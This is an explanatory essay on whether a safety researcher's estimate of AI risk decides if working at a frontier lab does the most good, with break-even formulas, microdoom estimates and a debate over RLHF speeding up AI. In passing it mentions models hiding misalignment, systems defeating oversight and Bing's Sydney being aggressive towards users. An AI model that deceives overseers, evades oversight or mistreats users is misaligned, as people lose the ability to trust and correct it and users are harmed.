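# Does an AI safety researcher's risk estimate determine where their work has most value?

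## What is the argument that a risk estimate decides where a safety researcher should work?

AI safety researchers study how to prevent advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, including human extinction. Some work for the companies that build the most capable AI models. Others consider those jobs a mistake because they think a safety researcher there mostly helps the company build dangerous systems sooner. Both groups include people who know the technical literature well and want much the same outcome. One explanation is that the two groups estimate the difficulty of the safety problem differently, and each acts sensibly on its own estimate.

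### The work and the employers

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Most jobs there advance capabilities (what an AI system can do, whether or not it is safe) or help the business in other ways. A minority aim to reduce risk. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists such jobs in technical safety research, governance research, the design of company rules for releasing new models, and information security to stop thieves from copying a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model).

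The technical research centres on alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend, including when it is more capable than they are. Some of it changes how a system behaves. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for instance, people rate a model's answers, and training steers the model towards the kind they preferred. Other research helps people notice a misaligned system before they release it. Interpretability researchers study a network's internals to try to work out what it has learned, and evaluations test for dangerous abilities or tendencies. These, together with training on feedback from other AI models, are the "current methods" that labs use and extend.

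Alignment work and capabilities work overlap because a system that more reliably does what its developer intends is also a more useful product (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, *Safeguarding the safeguards*, 2023). RLHF made models easier to control and, according to 80,000 Hours, arguably sped up the whole field. Capability spillover is the part of safety work that makes AI more capable or makes it arrive sooner.

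A safety researcher can also work elsewhere. Independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research test models for dangerous capabilities. Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center are non-profit research groups, and universities including Berkeley, MIT and Cambridge also have research groups. Governments run the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Think tanks such as the Centre for the Governance of AI study policy, while Pause AI and ControlAI are campaign groups.

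*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety, and another 500 on policy, governance and advocacy. Only about 90 of the technical workers were at frontier labs, with 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. The UK institute alone had 50. These figures come from team pages, LinkedIn profiles, published papers and some guesswork, and they exclude lab employees who work on safety only part of the time. One reader replied that Google DeepMind's safety team already had more than 40 people. The labs' true share is probably higher than estimated, but even if it were double, most of the field would still work elsewhere.

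### Five terms

Imagine an interpretability researcher with a job offer from a frontier lab.

A safety researcher's risk estimate, often called p(doom), is the probability she assigns to advanced AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

Tractability is how far additional work on a problem raises the chance of solving it. Here the problem is aligning AI using current methods. It is fairly tractable if a hundred more researchers would raise the chance of success from 50% to 60%, but not if the chance would stay at 50%.

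A theory of change describes the steps by which a piece of work should improve the outcome. A safety researcher's might be that she finds the internal signs of deception in a model, builds a detector for them, and persuades the lab to hold back any model that sets it off.

A safety researcher's marginal effect is the difference her work makes compared with what would have happened without it. If the lab would otherwise hire someone almost as good, her marginal effect may be only the small difference in how well they do the job. 80,000 Hours doubts that replacement cancels out that much of a hire's effect, whether the work is good or harmful. Talent seems scarce at these companies, so an extra candidate adds to the total work they get done, and an offer is some evidence that she would do the job better than the next person.

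Her outside option is the most valuable work she could do without a job at a frontier lab, perhaps a post at METR.

People often confuse a risk estimate with a judgement of tractability. In the example above, both versions of the problem start from the same 50% chance of failure, but extra effort helps in only one. Tractability bears directly on the job offer, and a risk estimate can stand in for it only to the extent that people who expect a catastrophe do so because they think current methods will fail to solve alignment. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, for example, joined Anthropic in November 2025 while giving AI a double-digit probability of destroying humanity's future.

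### The argument in steps

1. If current methods can align AI systems more capable than people, a safety researcher at a frontier lab helps them to succeed, and this does more good than the capability spillover does harm.
2. If current methods cannot do it, the same researcher mainly helps the lab to move faster.
3. Informed people disagree about which of these cases holds.
4. Each researcher should take the job that, by that researcher's own lights, most improves the outcome.
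5. So optimists about current methods should join the labs, and pessimists should stay out.

People usually support the first premise by pointing to what a lab can offer. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, mentions large computing budgets, strong colleagues and access to models well ahead of anything public. Every other lab can use the resulting research if the lab publishes it, and even unpublished research may make the lab's own systems safer.

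The premise is weaker if alignment takes almost no effort, because one more alignment researcher would then add little, and most of the remaining dangers would be ones that alignment does not remove, such as people misusing obedient systems. The case for joining is strongest if current methods can work but only with a great deal of effort.

The second premise needs more defence, because failed safety research might be merely useless. Guest and colleagues describe several ways in which it could do harm. It may advance capabilities faster than safeguards. It may persuade companies and governments that the risk is low, so that they drop other precautions. It may also make a system safe enough that the developer wants to release it but not safe enough for the release to benefit society, a situation they call a "dangerous valley". They still think that funders and governments can manage these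 problems well enough to make support for alignment highly beneficial. Some pessimists disagree. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* states flatly that such work at DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic does harm in expectation, and the first of its four reasons is that containing ever more complex models is intractable.

Sammy Martin's essay *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023) combines the two premises, building on a thread by Chris Olah of Anthropic about how difficult alignment might be. Martin ranks scenarios by the technique that would be enough to align a transformative AI system. At level 1, systems turn out well by default, and at level 2, RLHF is enough. Levels 4 to 6 require better ways to supervise systems whose work people cannot check unaided, and by level 6 this includes examining the model's internals. By level 8, experiments no longer help and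 researchers need a theory in advance. Level 9 requires something other than deep learning (the training of large neural networks), which all current frontier models rely on. At level 10, alignment is impossible. Martin thinks strategies that are necessary in an easy scenario can be disastrous in a hard one, because an inadequate technique will still make a system look aligned for a while, and will often make it easier to sell.

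On this view, nobody can classify research as "alignment" or "capabilities" without first judging how hard alignment is. Someone who puts the problem at level 2 would count better RLHF as safety work, while someone who puts it at level 8 would see the same project as product development presented as safety work. This disagreement leads to a complaint that Martin hears in the field: "everyone more optimistic about alignment than me is just working on capabilities." Martin concludes that because nobody knows the true level, it is hard to be confident that any given technique does net harm.

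There is some survey evidence for the third premise. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that they fell into two clusters, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Even so, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Many respondents did not know specific AI safety concepts, so unfamiliarity may explain part of the disagreement. It does not explain why safety researchers disagree with one another, and what they say when they argue is better evidence about that.

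The fourth premise is a moral claim that not everybody accepts. A person can believe that nobody should help speed up AI while there is no plan to make it safe, whatever good the same job might also do. No estimate of tractability would settle where that person should work.

### The dispute under Rogero's post

Joe Rogero works on the communications team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that now does mostly advocacy. In June 2025 Rogero published *So You Want to Work at a Frontier AI Lab*, which advises engineers against working at one. Its main argument is that most safety work at the labs enables or excuses further scaling.

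One commenter objected that this argument fails if the labs have even a 20% chance of aligning a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. A motivated recruit could raise that chance, and raising it to 20.01% would be an extraordinary achievement for one person. A second commenter asked what harm the recruit might also do. If independent researchers would probably solve the problem given enough time, a recruit who slightly improves the lab's odds but also brings superintelligence closer leaves them less time, and may do more harm than good.

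The first commenter still disagreed, replying that anyone who grants that alignment is tractable at a frontier lab should see that joining does far more good than the speed-up does harm, and that the probabilities that would reverse this are unrealistic. The commenter argued that the advice to stay out depends on very controversial assumptions, namely that labs will fail at alignment and that non-profits can succeed. Most people who worry about AI reject these assumptions, the commenter said, even though the advice sounds like common sense for them, so its defenders should state the assumptions openly.

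The first commenter identified the assumption the argument depends on, but was too quick to draw a conclusion from it. If the problem is tractable, a recruit could do some good, but we would still need to know how much, and how that compares with the spillover and the outside option. In the second commenter's example, the lab had a real chance and joining could still be a mistake. The first commenter also gave no figures for what most worried people believe.

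The two did identify where they disagreed. The first expected successful alignment to look much like normal deep learning research, with close attention to how training shapes a model's behaviour. The second thought it odd to expect more of the kind of work that had produced the problem to also solve it, but admitted to knowing more about corporate behaviour than about the technical question. This is a disagreement about premise 3. Rogero does not oppose alignment research in general, and told a critic that many approaches are worth exploring even though most will probably fail.

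The question has since become more pressing inside the labs. *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes colleagues who feel caught, believing that less conscientious people will take their place if they stop, but that they may take part in enormous harm if they carry on. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that when another Anthropic researcher resigned that September, key staff who remained at the company publicly endorsed the warning that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe. Optimists may therefore tend to work inside the labs and pessimists outside, but this can be no more than a tendency.

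### What the argument would and would not explain

Three claims are easy to confuse. The first is that, given what a researcher believes about tractability, it is reasonable for them to join a lab or stay out. The second is that the belief is justified. The third is that people held their beliefs first and chose their employers accordingly, which is why lab staff and outsiders now differ.

The numbered argument supports only the claim that where a researcher should work follows from their risk estimate. It doesn't show that the estimate is correct. Someone who is sure that the ice will hold acts reasonably in walking across it, whether or not it holds. The historical claim, that researchers chose their jobs because of their estimates, can be false even if the argument is sound. For example, an engineer might join a lab for the salary and become hopeful about alignment only two years later.

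If lab staff really are more optimistic than outsiders, there are at least three possible reasons. (The difference is plausible but not well measured; Carlsmith, for example, had the impression on joining Anthropic of being substantially more worried about misalignment than the typical person there.)

Sorting is the explanation that fits the argument. People with different beliefs choose different organisations, or different employers choose them. 80,000 Hours warns job candidates that they will get a biased picture of a lab if they listen only to employees who speak well of it. Most of these employees are honest, it says, but they are a selected group who believe in the company's decisions.

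Influence occurs when an organisation changes people's beliefs after they join. Some of the people 80,000 Hours consulted advised against lab jobs for this reason. Such changes can be reasonable, since colleagues may have good arguments and lab staff see evidence that outsiders do not. Carlsmith worried about the echo chamber and planned to stay in touch with people who held other views, but he declined to promise that he would learn nothing that brought him closer to his new colleagues' outlook.

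Another possibility is motivated reasoning, which means reaching a belief partly because it is comfortable, profitable or flattering. At a lab, high pay and company shares are the most obvious possible sources of bias. The second commenter under Rogero's post suspected that most people who expect deep learning to solve alignment came to believe it because it was convenient, since it lets them take enjoyable, prestigious jobs without guilt. The first commenter had heard theorists accused of the same thing, on the grounds that doubting mainstream methods excuses them from a fiercely competitive field and leaves them with a pleasant non-profit job. Neither commenter offered evidence about anyone's actual reasons.

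Motivated reasoning is also the hardest of the three to detect from outside. It looks like sorting when someone who wants a lab job talks themselves into optimism before applying, and like influence when someone grows more hopeful as their shares gain value. A single survey of opinions inside and outside the labs could not separate these cases, because all of them would produce the same gap between the two groups. Telling them apart would require knowing what people believed before they had an offer to consider, and what made them change their minds afterwards.

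## At what odds does work inside a lab beat work outside it?

The interpretability researcher with a job offer can turn the argument into a calculation by guessing five numbers. The first is t, her probability that alignment is tractable with current methods. If it is tractable, her work at the lab lowers the chance of a catastrophe by b, and her outside option lowers it by o1. If it is not, her work at the lab raises that chance by c, because it also advances capabilities, while her outside option still lowers it by o2.

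*When is AI safety research harmful?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the same two cases in words and recommends building a formal model of them and estimating its parameters. Even a very small model shows what the decision depends on.

### The break-even probability

Averaged over the two cases, the researcher's expected reduction in risk is:

- at the lab: t × b − (1 − t) × c
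- elsewhere: t × o1 + (1 − t) × o2

(Spillover can do harm in the tractable case as well, so b is what remains after subtracting that harm.) The lab is the better choice when

t × (b − o1) > (1 − t) × (c + o2)

The left side is what she gains by joining if alignment is tractable. The right side is what she loses if it is not, which includes both the damage she does and the good she would have done elsewhere. The two sides are equal at the break-even probability:

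t* = (c + o2) / (b − o1 + c + o2)

The researcher should join the lab if her odds on tractability, t to (1 − t), are higher than (c + o2) to (b − o1). This formula assumes that b is greater than o1. If her outside option is at least as good as the lab when current methods work, and better when they fail, no value of t favours joining.

For illustration, if b = 50, o1 = 10, c = 20 and o2 = 20, all in millionths of a probability of catastrophe, the break-even probability is 40/80, or 0.5. A researcher at t = 0.3 should stay out and one at t = 0.6 should join, and if they agree on the other four numbers, neither is making a mistake. The next table keeps b and o1 fixed and changes c and o2.

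| | c = 20, o2 = 20 | c = 5, o2 = 5 | c = 100, o2 = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-even probability | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.75 |
| Lab / outside at t = 0.3 | 1 / 17 | 11.5 / 6.5 | −55 / 17 |
| Lab / outside at t = 0.6 | 22 / 14 | 28 / 8 | −10 / 14 |

With little spillover and a weak outside option, both researchers should join. With heavy spillover, both should stay out, including the one who thinks current methods will probably work. Their different estimates of t lead to different choices only in the first column. Two people with the same estimate of t can also choose differently because one has a better outside option or expects more spillover.

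In the first column, the researcher at t = 0.3 would do slightly more good than harm at the lab. She should still turn the job down, because she would do 17 times as much good elsewhere. With these numbers, lab work does net harm only when t is below c/(b + c), or about 0.29. Between 0.29 and 0.5, it does net good but is still the wrong choice. The commenters under Rogero's post argued mostly about whether a recruit does more good than harm, but answering that would not have settled where the recruit should work.

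The example also treats the five numbers as independent, which they rarely are. Someone who thinks alignment is very hard often also thinks that speeding up AI is very dangerous, and so has a low t and a high c. When such a person disagrees with an optimist, readers can easily attribute the whole difference to t, even though part of it comes from c.

### Estimates of one researcher's effect

The 50 in the example is invented, but several people have published estimates of the same kind. Nobody has measured how much risk a safety researcher averts, so people usually guess the effect of the whole field and then work out one person's share.

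*How much does work in AI safety help the world?* introduced an online calculator for estimating the value of safety work, based on Owen Cotton-Barratt's method. Users estimate the total existential risk from highly capable AI, the size of the safety community when such systems arrive, and the share of bad outcomes that a community twice that size would avert. If someone answers 10%, 1,000 people and one tenth, doubling the community would avert one percentage point of risk, or 0.001 percentage points per additional person. The calculator's creators expected its answers to be correct to within a few orders of magnitude. One user complained that it had replaced their confusion about the original question with confusion about two of the inputs.

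*Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* calls one millionth of a probability of existential catastrophe a microdoom. It offers three models, which it describes as extremely naive:

- In the first, risk falls by 20 percentage points as the workforce grows to an ideal size of 100,000, but each recruit helps less than the one before, because the benefit grows with the logarithm of the workforce. The next person to join a field of 350 averts 49 microdooms.
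- In the second, the existing 350 people reduce risk by 10 points between them, and a tenth of them account for 90% of the effect. The mean is 286 microdooms per person, but the median is only 31.
- In the third, growth from 350 people to 10,000 reduces risk by 10 points in a straight line, so each recruit averts about 10.

The first answer depends heavily on the size of the field. With the roughly 1,100 people who worked in AI safety by 2025, the same formula gives 16 microdooms instead of 49.

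The 286 is an average, 10% divided by 350, but a job candidate needs to know her marginal effect. Taylor (2022), in *Expected impact of a career in AI safety*, also began by dividing the field's chance of averting disaster by the number of people in it. A reader objected that 500 people surely have much more than half the chance that 1,000 have, so later recruits must add less than the average. The reader suggested assuming that each doubling of the field's total effort cuts risk by a fixed percentage, perhaps 5–10%, and Taylor added a correction for marginal impact. Another commenter doubted that anyone could specify how talent turns into results, since the relationship might be irregular. For example, a brilliant researcher might be unable to solve alignment alone, while an organisation built around that person could.

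*What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* (2026), by a first-year university student choosing a career, uses the doubling rule with a 5% cut. The student expected to contribute 1.7 researcher-years, adjusted for inexperience, to a field total of about 15,000, and assumed that 30% of this contribution would not have happened otherwise. With a 0.75% chance of AI catastrophe, this gives about 0.02 microdooms for the whole career. But the student had mistakenly attributed the 0.75% to Samotsvety, a forecasting group whose actual estimate was 25%. Correcting that alone multiplies the result by 33, to about 0.6 microdooms. The student now endorses the post only as a demonstration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

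*Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* (2026) assumes a 50% chance that the field cuts risk by 5 percentage points and divides the credit equally among 2,500 researchers, which gives 10 microdooms each. Its low estimate assumes a 1% chance of a 1-point cut and divides the credit among 10,000 people, which gives 0.01 microdooms each.

These estimates run from 0.01 to 286 microdooms, and the inputs responsible for most of the range are guesses. This uncertainty about scale need not affect the job decision, because the break-even probability depends only on the ratios between b, c, o1 and o2. Multiplying all four by ten leaves it unchanged. But the published estimates give little information about those ratios. They cover the field as a whole, without separating lab work from other work. They also combine the worlds where current methods succeed with those where they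 fail, and most of them leave out c.

One reader of the student's post called this the model's biggest omission, because the reader believed that much past safety research had done harm by making AI easier to commercialise. The student suggested assuming a 90% chance that safety work cuts risk by 10% per doubling of staff and a 10% chance that it raises risk by the same amount, for an expected cut of 8%. This is the two-case model with t = 0.9, b equal to c, and no outside option. The reader was not much interested in better inputs, and thought nobody should start a career in safety without a theory of why safety work had done harm before and how to avoid repeating it.

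Another commenter pointed to a model by the research group Rethink Priorities. Its default settings give a small alignment project a 96.4% chance of having no effect, and a 70% chance that any effect it does have is good. *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* has no term for whether the effect is good or bad. Its author expected some people's work to be net negative, but noted that everyone seemed to disagree about whose.

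*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the scenarios it considers, even with no value placed on future generations. Whether spending as much as 5% is justified depends on how effective the spending would be, and the microdoom estimates rely on guesses about the same thing.

### From two cases to a spectrum

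The value of lab work depends on whether alignment is easy, hard but possible, or hopeless. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divides the possible scenarios into three groups and says what the company's work would achieve in each.

In the optimistic scenarios, techniques that existed in 2023 are largely sufficient for alignment. These include RLHF and Constitutional AI, a method in which an AI model supplies much of the feedback by applying written principles. Catastrophic safety failures are then unlikely whatever Anthropic does, so its alignment research mostly delivers the benefits of AI sooner and reduces nearer-term harms. The company might turn to helping policymakers with other dangers, such as shifts in power between countries.

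In the intermediate scenarios, a catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. Anthropic would identify the dangers and find and spread safe ways to train powerful systems. It expects safety research to make the most difference in these scenarios.

In the pessimistic scenarios, people cannot control a system broadly more intelligent than they are, so nobody should build one. Anthropic would then try to show that safety techniques cannot prevent a disaster and "sound the alarm" so that institutions can stop the development of dangerous AI.

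The two-case model treats lab work as purely harmful when current methods fail. If the work also produces persuasive evidence of danger, the value of that evidence should be subtracted from the spillover, which could make c negative. With the first example's other numbers, a c of −10 lowers the break-even probability from 0.5 to 0.2. At −20, the value of the evidence minus the spillover equals the value of her outside option, so the break-even probability is zero and she should join however pessimistic she is. The evidence has this value only if somebody can act on it, so the result depends on whether a halt is feasible. The evidence also has to arrive in time, and Anthropic concedes that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist.

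Anthropic describes its research as a portfolio that should be useful in optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios. But parts of that portfolio might damage one another. Building frontier models gives researchers something to study in the intermediate scenarios, and it is the source of the danger in the pessimistic ones.

Two colleagues at the same lab with the same value of t could have different break-even probabilities because they do different kinds of research. Anthropic distinguishes research that develops new ways to train safer models from research that tests whether those methods work. It expects the first kind to have the most impact if alignment is quite tractable, and the second to become more important the harder alignment turns out to be.

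To use three scenarios, the researcher needs a probability for each scenario and a value for each job in each one. Suppose, again only for illustration, that lab work averts 5 microdooms in an optimistic scenario and 50 in an intermediate one, but adds 20 in a pessimistic one. Outside work averts 10 in the optimistic scenario, 10 in the intermediate one and 20 in the pessimistic one. It averts more than lab work in the optimistic scenario because the main danger left there is misuse.

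| Researcher | Optimistic | Intermediate | Pessimistic | Value of lab work | Value of outside work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 7% | 3% | 7.4 | 10.3 |
| Middle view | 20% | 50% | 30% | 20 | 13 |
| Pessimist | 10% | 20% | 70% | −3.5 | 17 |

Only the researcher with the middle view should join the lab, because the pessimist would do harm there and the strong optimist would have little left to do.

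Chris Olah's thread, which inspired Martin's ten levels, used a finer scale that compared alignment to problems in other fields. Alignment might be trivial, as hard as inventing the steam engine, carrying out the Apollo programme or solving P versus NP, or it might be impossible. P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. Olah's graph shows how different groups spread their probability across this scale.

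*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) tries to convert the landmarks into person-years, using rough estimates from AI models. Making steam engines reasonably safe took about 15,000 to 30,000 person-years over two centuries. Reaching the Moon took about 3.5 million, counting from the first work on the rocket equation. Alignment has taken between 3,600 and 27,000 so far. After 3,600 person-years, steam safety had reached its state of about 1870, when engineers could see the outline of a solution, and rocketry had reached the V-2 of 1945. In the essay's view, alignment seems less advanced than steam safety was at that point and more advanced than rocketry was, so the essay places its difficulty between the two and guesses that 10–20% of the work is done. This is a judgement by analogy, and the AI models gave different estimates of how much alignment work there had been.

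The essay's estimate for P versus NP is more useful here. Mathematicians had put only about 3,000 to 6,000 person-years into the problem, and the author guesses that it might need up to 60,000, far fewer than Apollo took. Beyond Apollo, the scale therefore measures how far progress depends on a new idea that few people are equipped to look for, rather than the amount of work. A government could speed up Apollo by hiring more engineers, but it would be much harder to speed up a solution to P versus NP by hiring more people.

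An alignment problem as large as Apollo could therefore be tractable even though each researcher's b was small. If everyone's work counted equally, one researcher's five years would be 1/5,000 of the work on a problem that needs 25,000 person-years, but 1/700,000 of the work on a problem as large as Apollo.

Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that the Apollo level of difficulty is still very possible and that little evidence so far rules it out. He thinks current models are fairly well aligned, and that if alignment required only removing easily detected bad behaviour, it would be trivial or at steam-engine level. But researchers have so far been able to check models' work by reading it. They have not yet overseen systems whose work they cannot understand, and the misaligned models they have found were bad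 at hiding their misalignment.

Evidence can settle one part of the question and leave the rest open, as it did with Hubinger's estimates. In early 2024, Hubinger gave a 5–10% chance that the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, would produce catastrophic misalignment by itself. By late 2025, the estimate had fallen to 1–5%. But the largest of the early estimates, 20–25%, was for using rewards to train models to pursue long-term goals in the world, and developers had not yet done enough of that to test it. Jan Leike, another Anthropic researcher, likewise says in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* (2026) that the field is still working "on easy mode" because its models are not really superhuman.

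Martin's scale, in *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, is the most detailed of the three. At level 3, Constitutional AI is enough. At level 7, systems routinely defeat oversight, but researchers can still contain them and learn from dangerous experiments. The levels are not evenly spaced, and Martin suspects big jumps in difficulty between 5 and 6 and between 7 and 8. In 2023 Martin judged that developers were using techniques from levels 2 and 3 on their best models, and that there was substantial research on levels 4 to 6. On this scale, t is roughly the probability that the true level is 6 or below.

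That level may rise as models improve. Martin thought GPT-4 plausibly needed techniques from level 2 or 3, and a somewhat stronger successor might need level 5. A researcher who is right about today's models could still be badly wrong about t, which concerns systems more capable than people.

The value of t also depends on what counts as success. Under a strict standard, a method must keep working however intelligent the system becomes. A looser standard requires only that the method can align a system capable of reducing the remaining risk, perhaps by doing alignment research itself. Martin cites Leike and colleagues as saying that no known method meets the strict standard and that meeting it is unnecessary. Two researchers using different standards could agree about every experiment and still report very different values of t.

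Spillover may also vary along the scale. *How difficult is AI Alignment?*, a follow-up to Martin's post, describes alignment and capabilities research as increasingly disconnected at higher levels. If so, a researcher who improves RLHF should expect a larger c than one who works on a theory of how models generalise, even at the same lab.

### The logistic success curve

The strong optimist's small payoff follows from the more general idea that effort multiplies the odds of success rather than adding percentage points. *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a 2017 dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applies this idea to a start-up that builds trading drones and has a boss with no interest in security. An investor hopes that good advice could raise the chance of a secure product from 0% to 10%. A security expert replies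 that advice would only multiply the odds. If the odds against the project are 1,000,000 to 1, advice that multiplies the odds of success by five improves them to 200,000 to 1, and the chance still rounds to zero. The expert would think differently about a project that started with a 15% chance, which the same fivefold improvement in odds would raise to 47%.

The arithmetic is simple. If p is the chance of success, the odds are p/(1 − p). When a little extra work multiplies the odds by 1 + e, where e is small, the chance of success rises by about

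e × p × (1 − p)

The product p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5. It falls to 0.09 when p is 0.1 or 0.9, and to about 0.01 when p is 0.01 or 0.99. As effort accumulates, the chance of success follows an S-shaped logistic curve, which is steepest in the middle and nearly flat at both ends.

Suppose a researcher improves the odds of success by one part in 5,000. If p, the probability of success, is 0.5, she averts 50 microdooms, the value of b in the first example. She averts 18 if p is 0.1 or 0.9, and 2 if p is 0.01 or 0.99. The extreme pessimist and the extreme optimist therefore have equally weak reasons to do technical work, because the pessimist expects it to fail and the optimist expects success without it.

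The curve assumes that a piece of work always multiplies the odds by the same factor. This is a reasonable first guess for a project with many separate obstacles, but nobody has tested it for alignment. The assumption fails if success depends on one discovery, because ordinary work may then achieve nothing until somebody makes it. It also fails if safety comes in degrees. *When is AI safety research harmful?* argues that if safety is all or nothing, research has the most effect when the field has already done a moderate amount, which fits the logistic curve. But if a partly aligned system does less damage than a misaligned one, even research that falls well short of a solution reduces the harm.

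A more common mistake is to use a personal probability of success as p in the formula. One researcher may say 50% because she thinks the outcome is close enough for extra work to change it. Another may say 50% because she thinks alignment is either almost certain to succeed or almost certain to fail, and she cannot tell which. If the second researcher gives equal weight to a world where the chance of success is 99% and one where it is 1%, p(1 − p) is only about 0.01 in each. Her work is then worth about 2 microdooms, compared with 50 for the first researcher, who therefore has 25 times as much reason to do technical research even though their risk estimates are the same.

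The curve also does not directly measure harm. If spillover does harm by leaving less time for the same safety research, it too multiplies the odds, by a factor slightly below one. The harm then shrinks in proportion to p(1 − p), just as the benefit does. A researcher who became more pessimistic would expect her work to do less good and less harm, in the same ratio as before, so her pessimism alone would give her no reason to think that lab work does more harm than good.

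If current methods are hopeless, spillover can do serious harm only by spoiling some other way of avoiding a catastrophe. A faster lab might leave too little time for a different approach to alignment, or make a halt harder to achieve. Outside work also depends on there being some other way to succeed, and o2 is small if there is none. If a researcher believes that current methods will probably fail and that nothing else has much chance, both c and o2 might be as low as 1 microdoom. With b and o1 still at 50 and 10, her break-even probability would be about 0.05, so she should take the lab job even if she gives current methods only a 10% chance.

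## How much does safety work inside a lab speed up capabilities?

In the worked examples, raising c, the harm from capability spillover, from 20 to 100 microdooms moved the break-even probability from 0.5 to 0.75. Those values of c were invented. Estimates of spillover usually measure how much sooner powerful AI will arrive because of a piece of work, and they range from almost nothing to a few months.

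To put such answers on the same scale, suppose that one more year before powerful AI arrives would cut the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point. Each day of speed-up then adds about 27 microdooms, so a researcher whose safety work averts 50 microdooms would cancel that benefit if she also brought powerful AI forward by about two days. The one percentage point is only an illustration, and the lost time matters only if somebody would have used it well.

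Safety work might speed up capabilities in four ways. It can make models more useful, which brings in money to develop the next ones. Capabilities teams can reuse its methods in training. A reputation for safety can help a lab hire people and resist regulation. And a stronger lab can push its rivals to move faster.

Rogero's case against lab jobs relies mostly on the first two. Labs put far more effort into making AI powerful than into making it safe, so Rogero expects them to find any use a safety result has in capabilities. For example, RLHF gave the labs marketable chatbots. Scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check unaided, depends on building systems that match or surpass human researchers before anyone has solved alignment. Developers can even train models to do better on tests for dangerous abilities.

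Rogero also doubts that one more researcher would much improve a lab's odds of solving alignment. But a researcher who adds little to safety may also do little to speed up capabilities. Rogero's argument therefore depends on the effect on capabilities being larger than the effect on safety. Rogero argues that it is, because commercial pressure favours research that helps the lab to scale.

*Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* adds that managers can order safety staff to do other work and fire them if they refuse, and that findings about dangerous capabilities can inspire colleagues to build them. Its evidence is mostly the labs' commercial history, such as OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft and Anthropic's pitch to investors for a model ten times more capable. This is good evidence of commercial pressure, but little evidence of how much one safety researcher adds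 to it.

### More useful models: the dispute over RLHF

Training GPT-3 on human feedback, a safety technique, improved its usefulness more than a hundredfold increase in size did. In OpenAI's 2022 results for the models trained this way, called InstructGPT, people preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the learned numbers in a model) to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The smaller model was much better at giving people what they had asked for, though it did not know more than the larger one.

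ChatGPT followed that November. Two months later, in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Paul Christiano (2023) defended his work on the technique at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. He expects the simplest workable alignment strategies to use people's judgements of a model's actions, as RLHF does, perhaps with help from AI. Before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought this was impractical for mundane reasons, so they weren't interested in the deeper ways it might fail. He argues that somebody had to build the basic version before others would study those failures and try to fix them.

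Christiano thought safety work on RLHF had sped up capabilities only slightly. He argued that imitation learning, in which a model copies examples of good answers, worked nearly as well, and that the more valuable RLHF became, the more certain it was that someone else would have developed it. He added that safety researchers were a small part of the workforce and weren't trying to speed anything up. In a later footnote, he made a wild guess that his work on RLHF and early language models had put him among the 100 people who most accelerated AI, but not the top 10. He estimated the acceleration at a few tenths of a percent over the period, which might have brought powerful AI forward by a few days. These figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days.

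A critic in the comments on Christiano's post thought this far too low. The critic believed that RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had added something like $10 billion to investment in AI. Christiano called that figure unreasonable, but accepted a rise of 2–5% once he learned that the critic was counting all AI investment in 2023, which the critic put at $200–500 billion. Overall, he guessed that releasing ChatGPT had brought powerful AI forward by 1–4 weeks. The critic guessed 8–16 weeks, partly because the new money was going more directly towards powerful AI than most investment does, and partly because ChatGPT might have set off a race between Google and Microsoft.

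Christiano and the critic also disagreed about how much of this to blame on RLHF. The critic said at least half. Christiano gave more weight to the free and convenient chat interface, and to how much the public had underestimated existing models. Two OpenAI models looked like a natural experiment, because OpenAI had trained text-davinci-003 with RLHF and text-davinci-002 without RLHF in the narrow sense. Christiano had seen only modest differences between them, but other commenters pointed out that their training data might also have differed. Then Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, began behaving aggressively towards users. The critic, relying on an outsider's guess that Microsoft had not used RLHF, took this as evidence that a chatbot without it was not commercially viable. The reply was that Microsoft had probably just trained Sydney badly, since Sydney repeated itself in ways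 that earlier models without RLHF did not.

These estimates are for a whole product, so one person's effect is only a fraction of them. The middle of the critic's range is 12 weeks. If RLHF accounts for half of that and 20 people share the responsibility equally, each brought powerful AI forward by about two days, which adds 57 microdooms at the rate above. The middle of Christiano's range gives less than half a day each, or about 12 microdooms, even if RLHF accounts for the same share. An additional recruit would have added less than the average, and even less if another company would soon have developed the technique.

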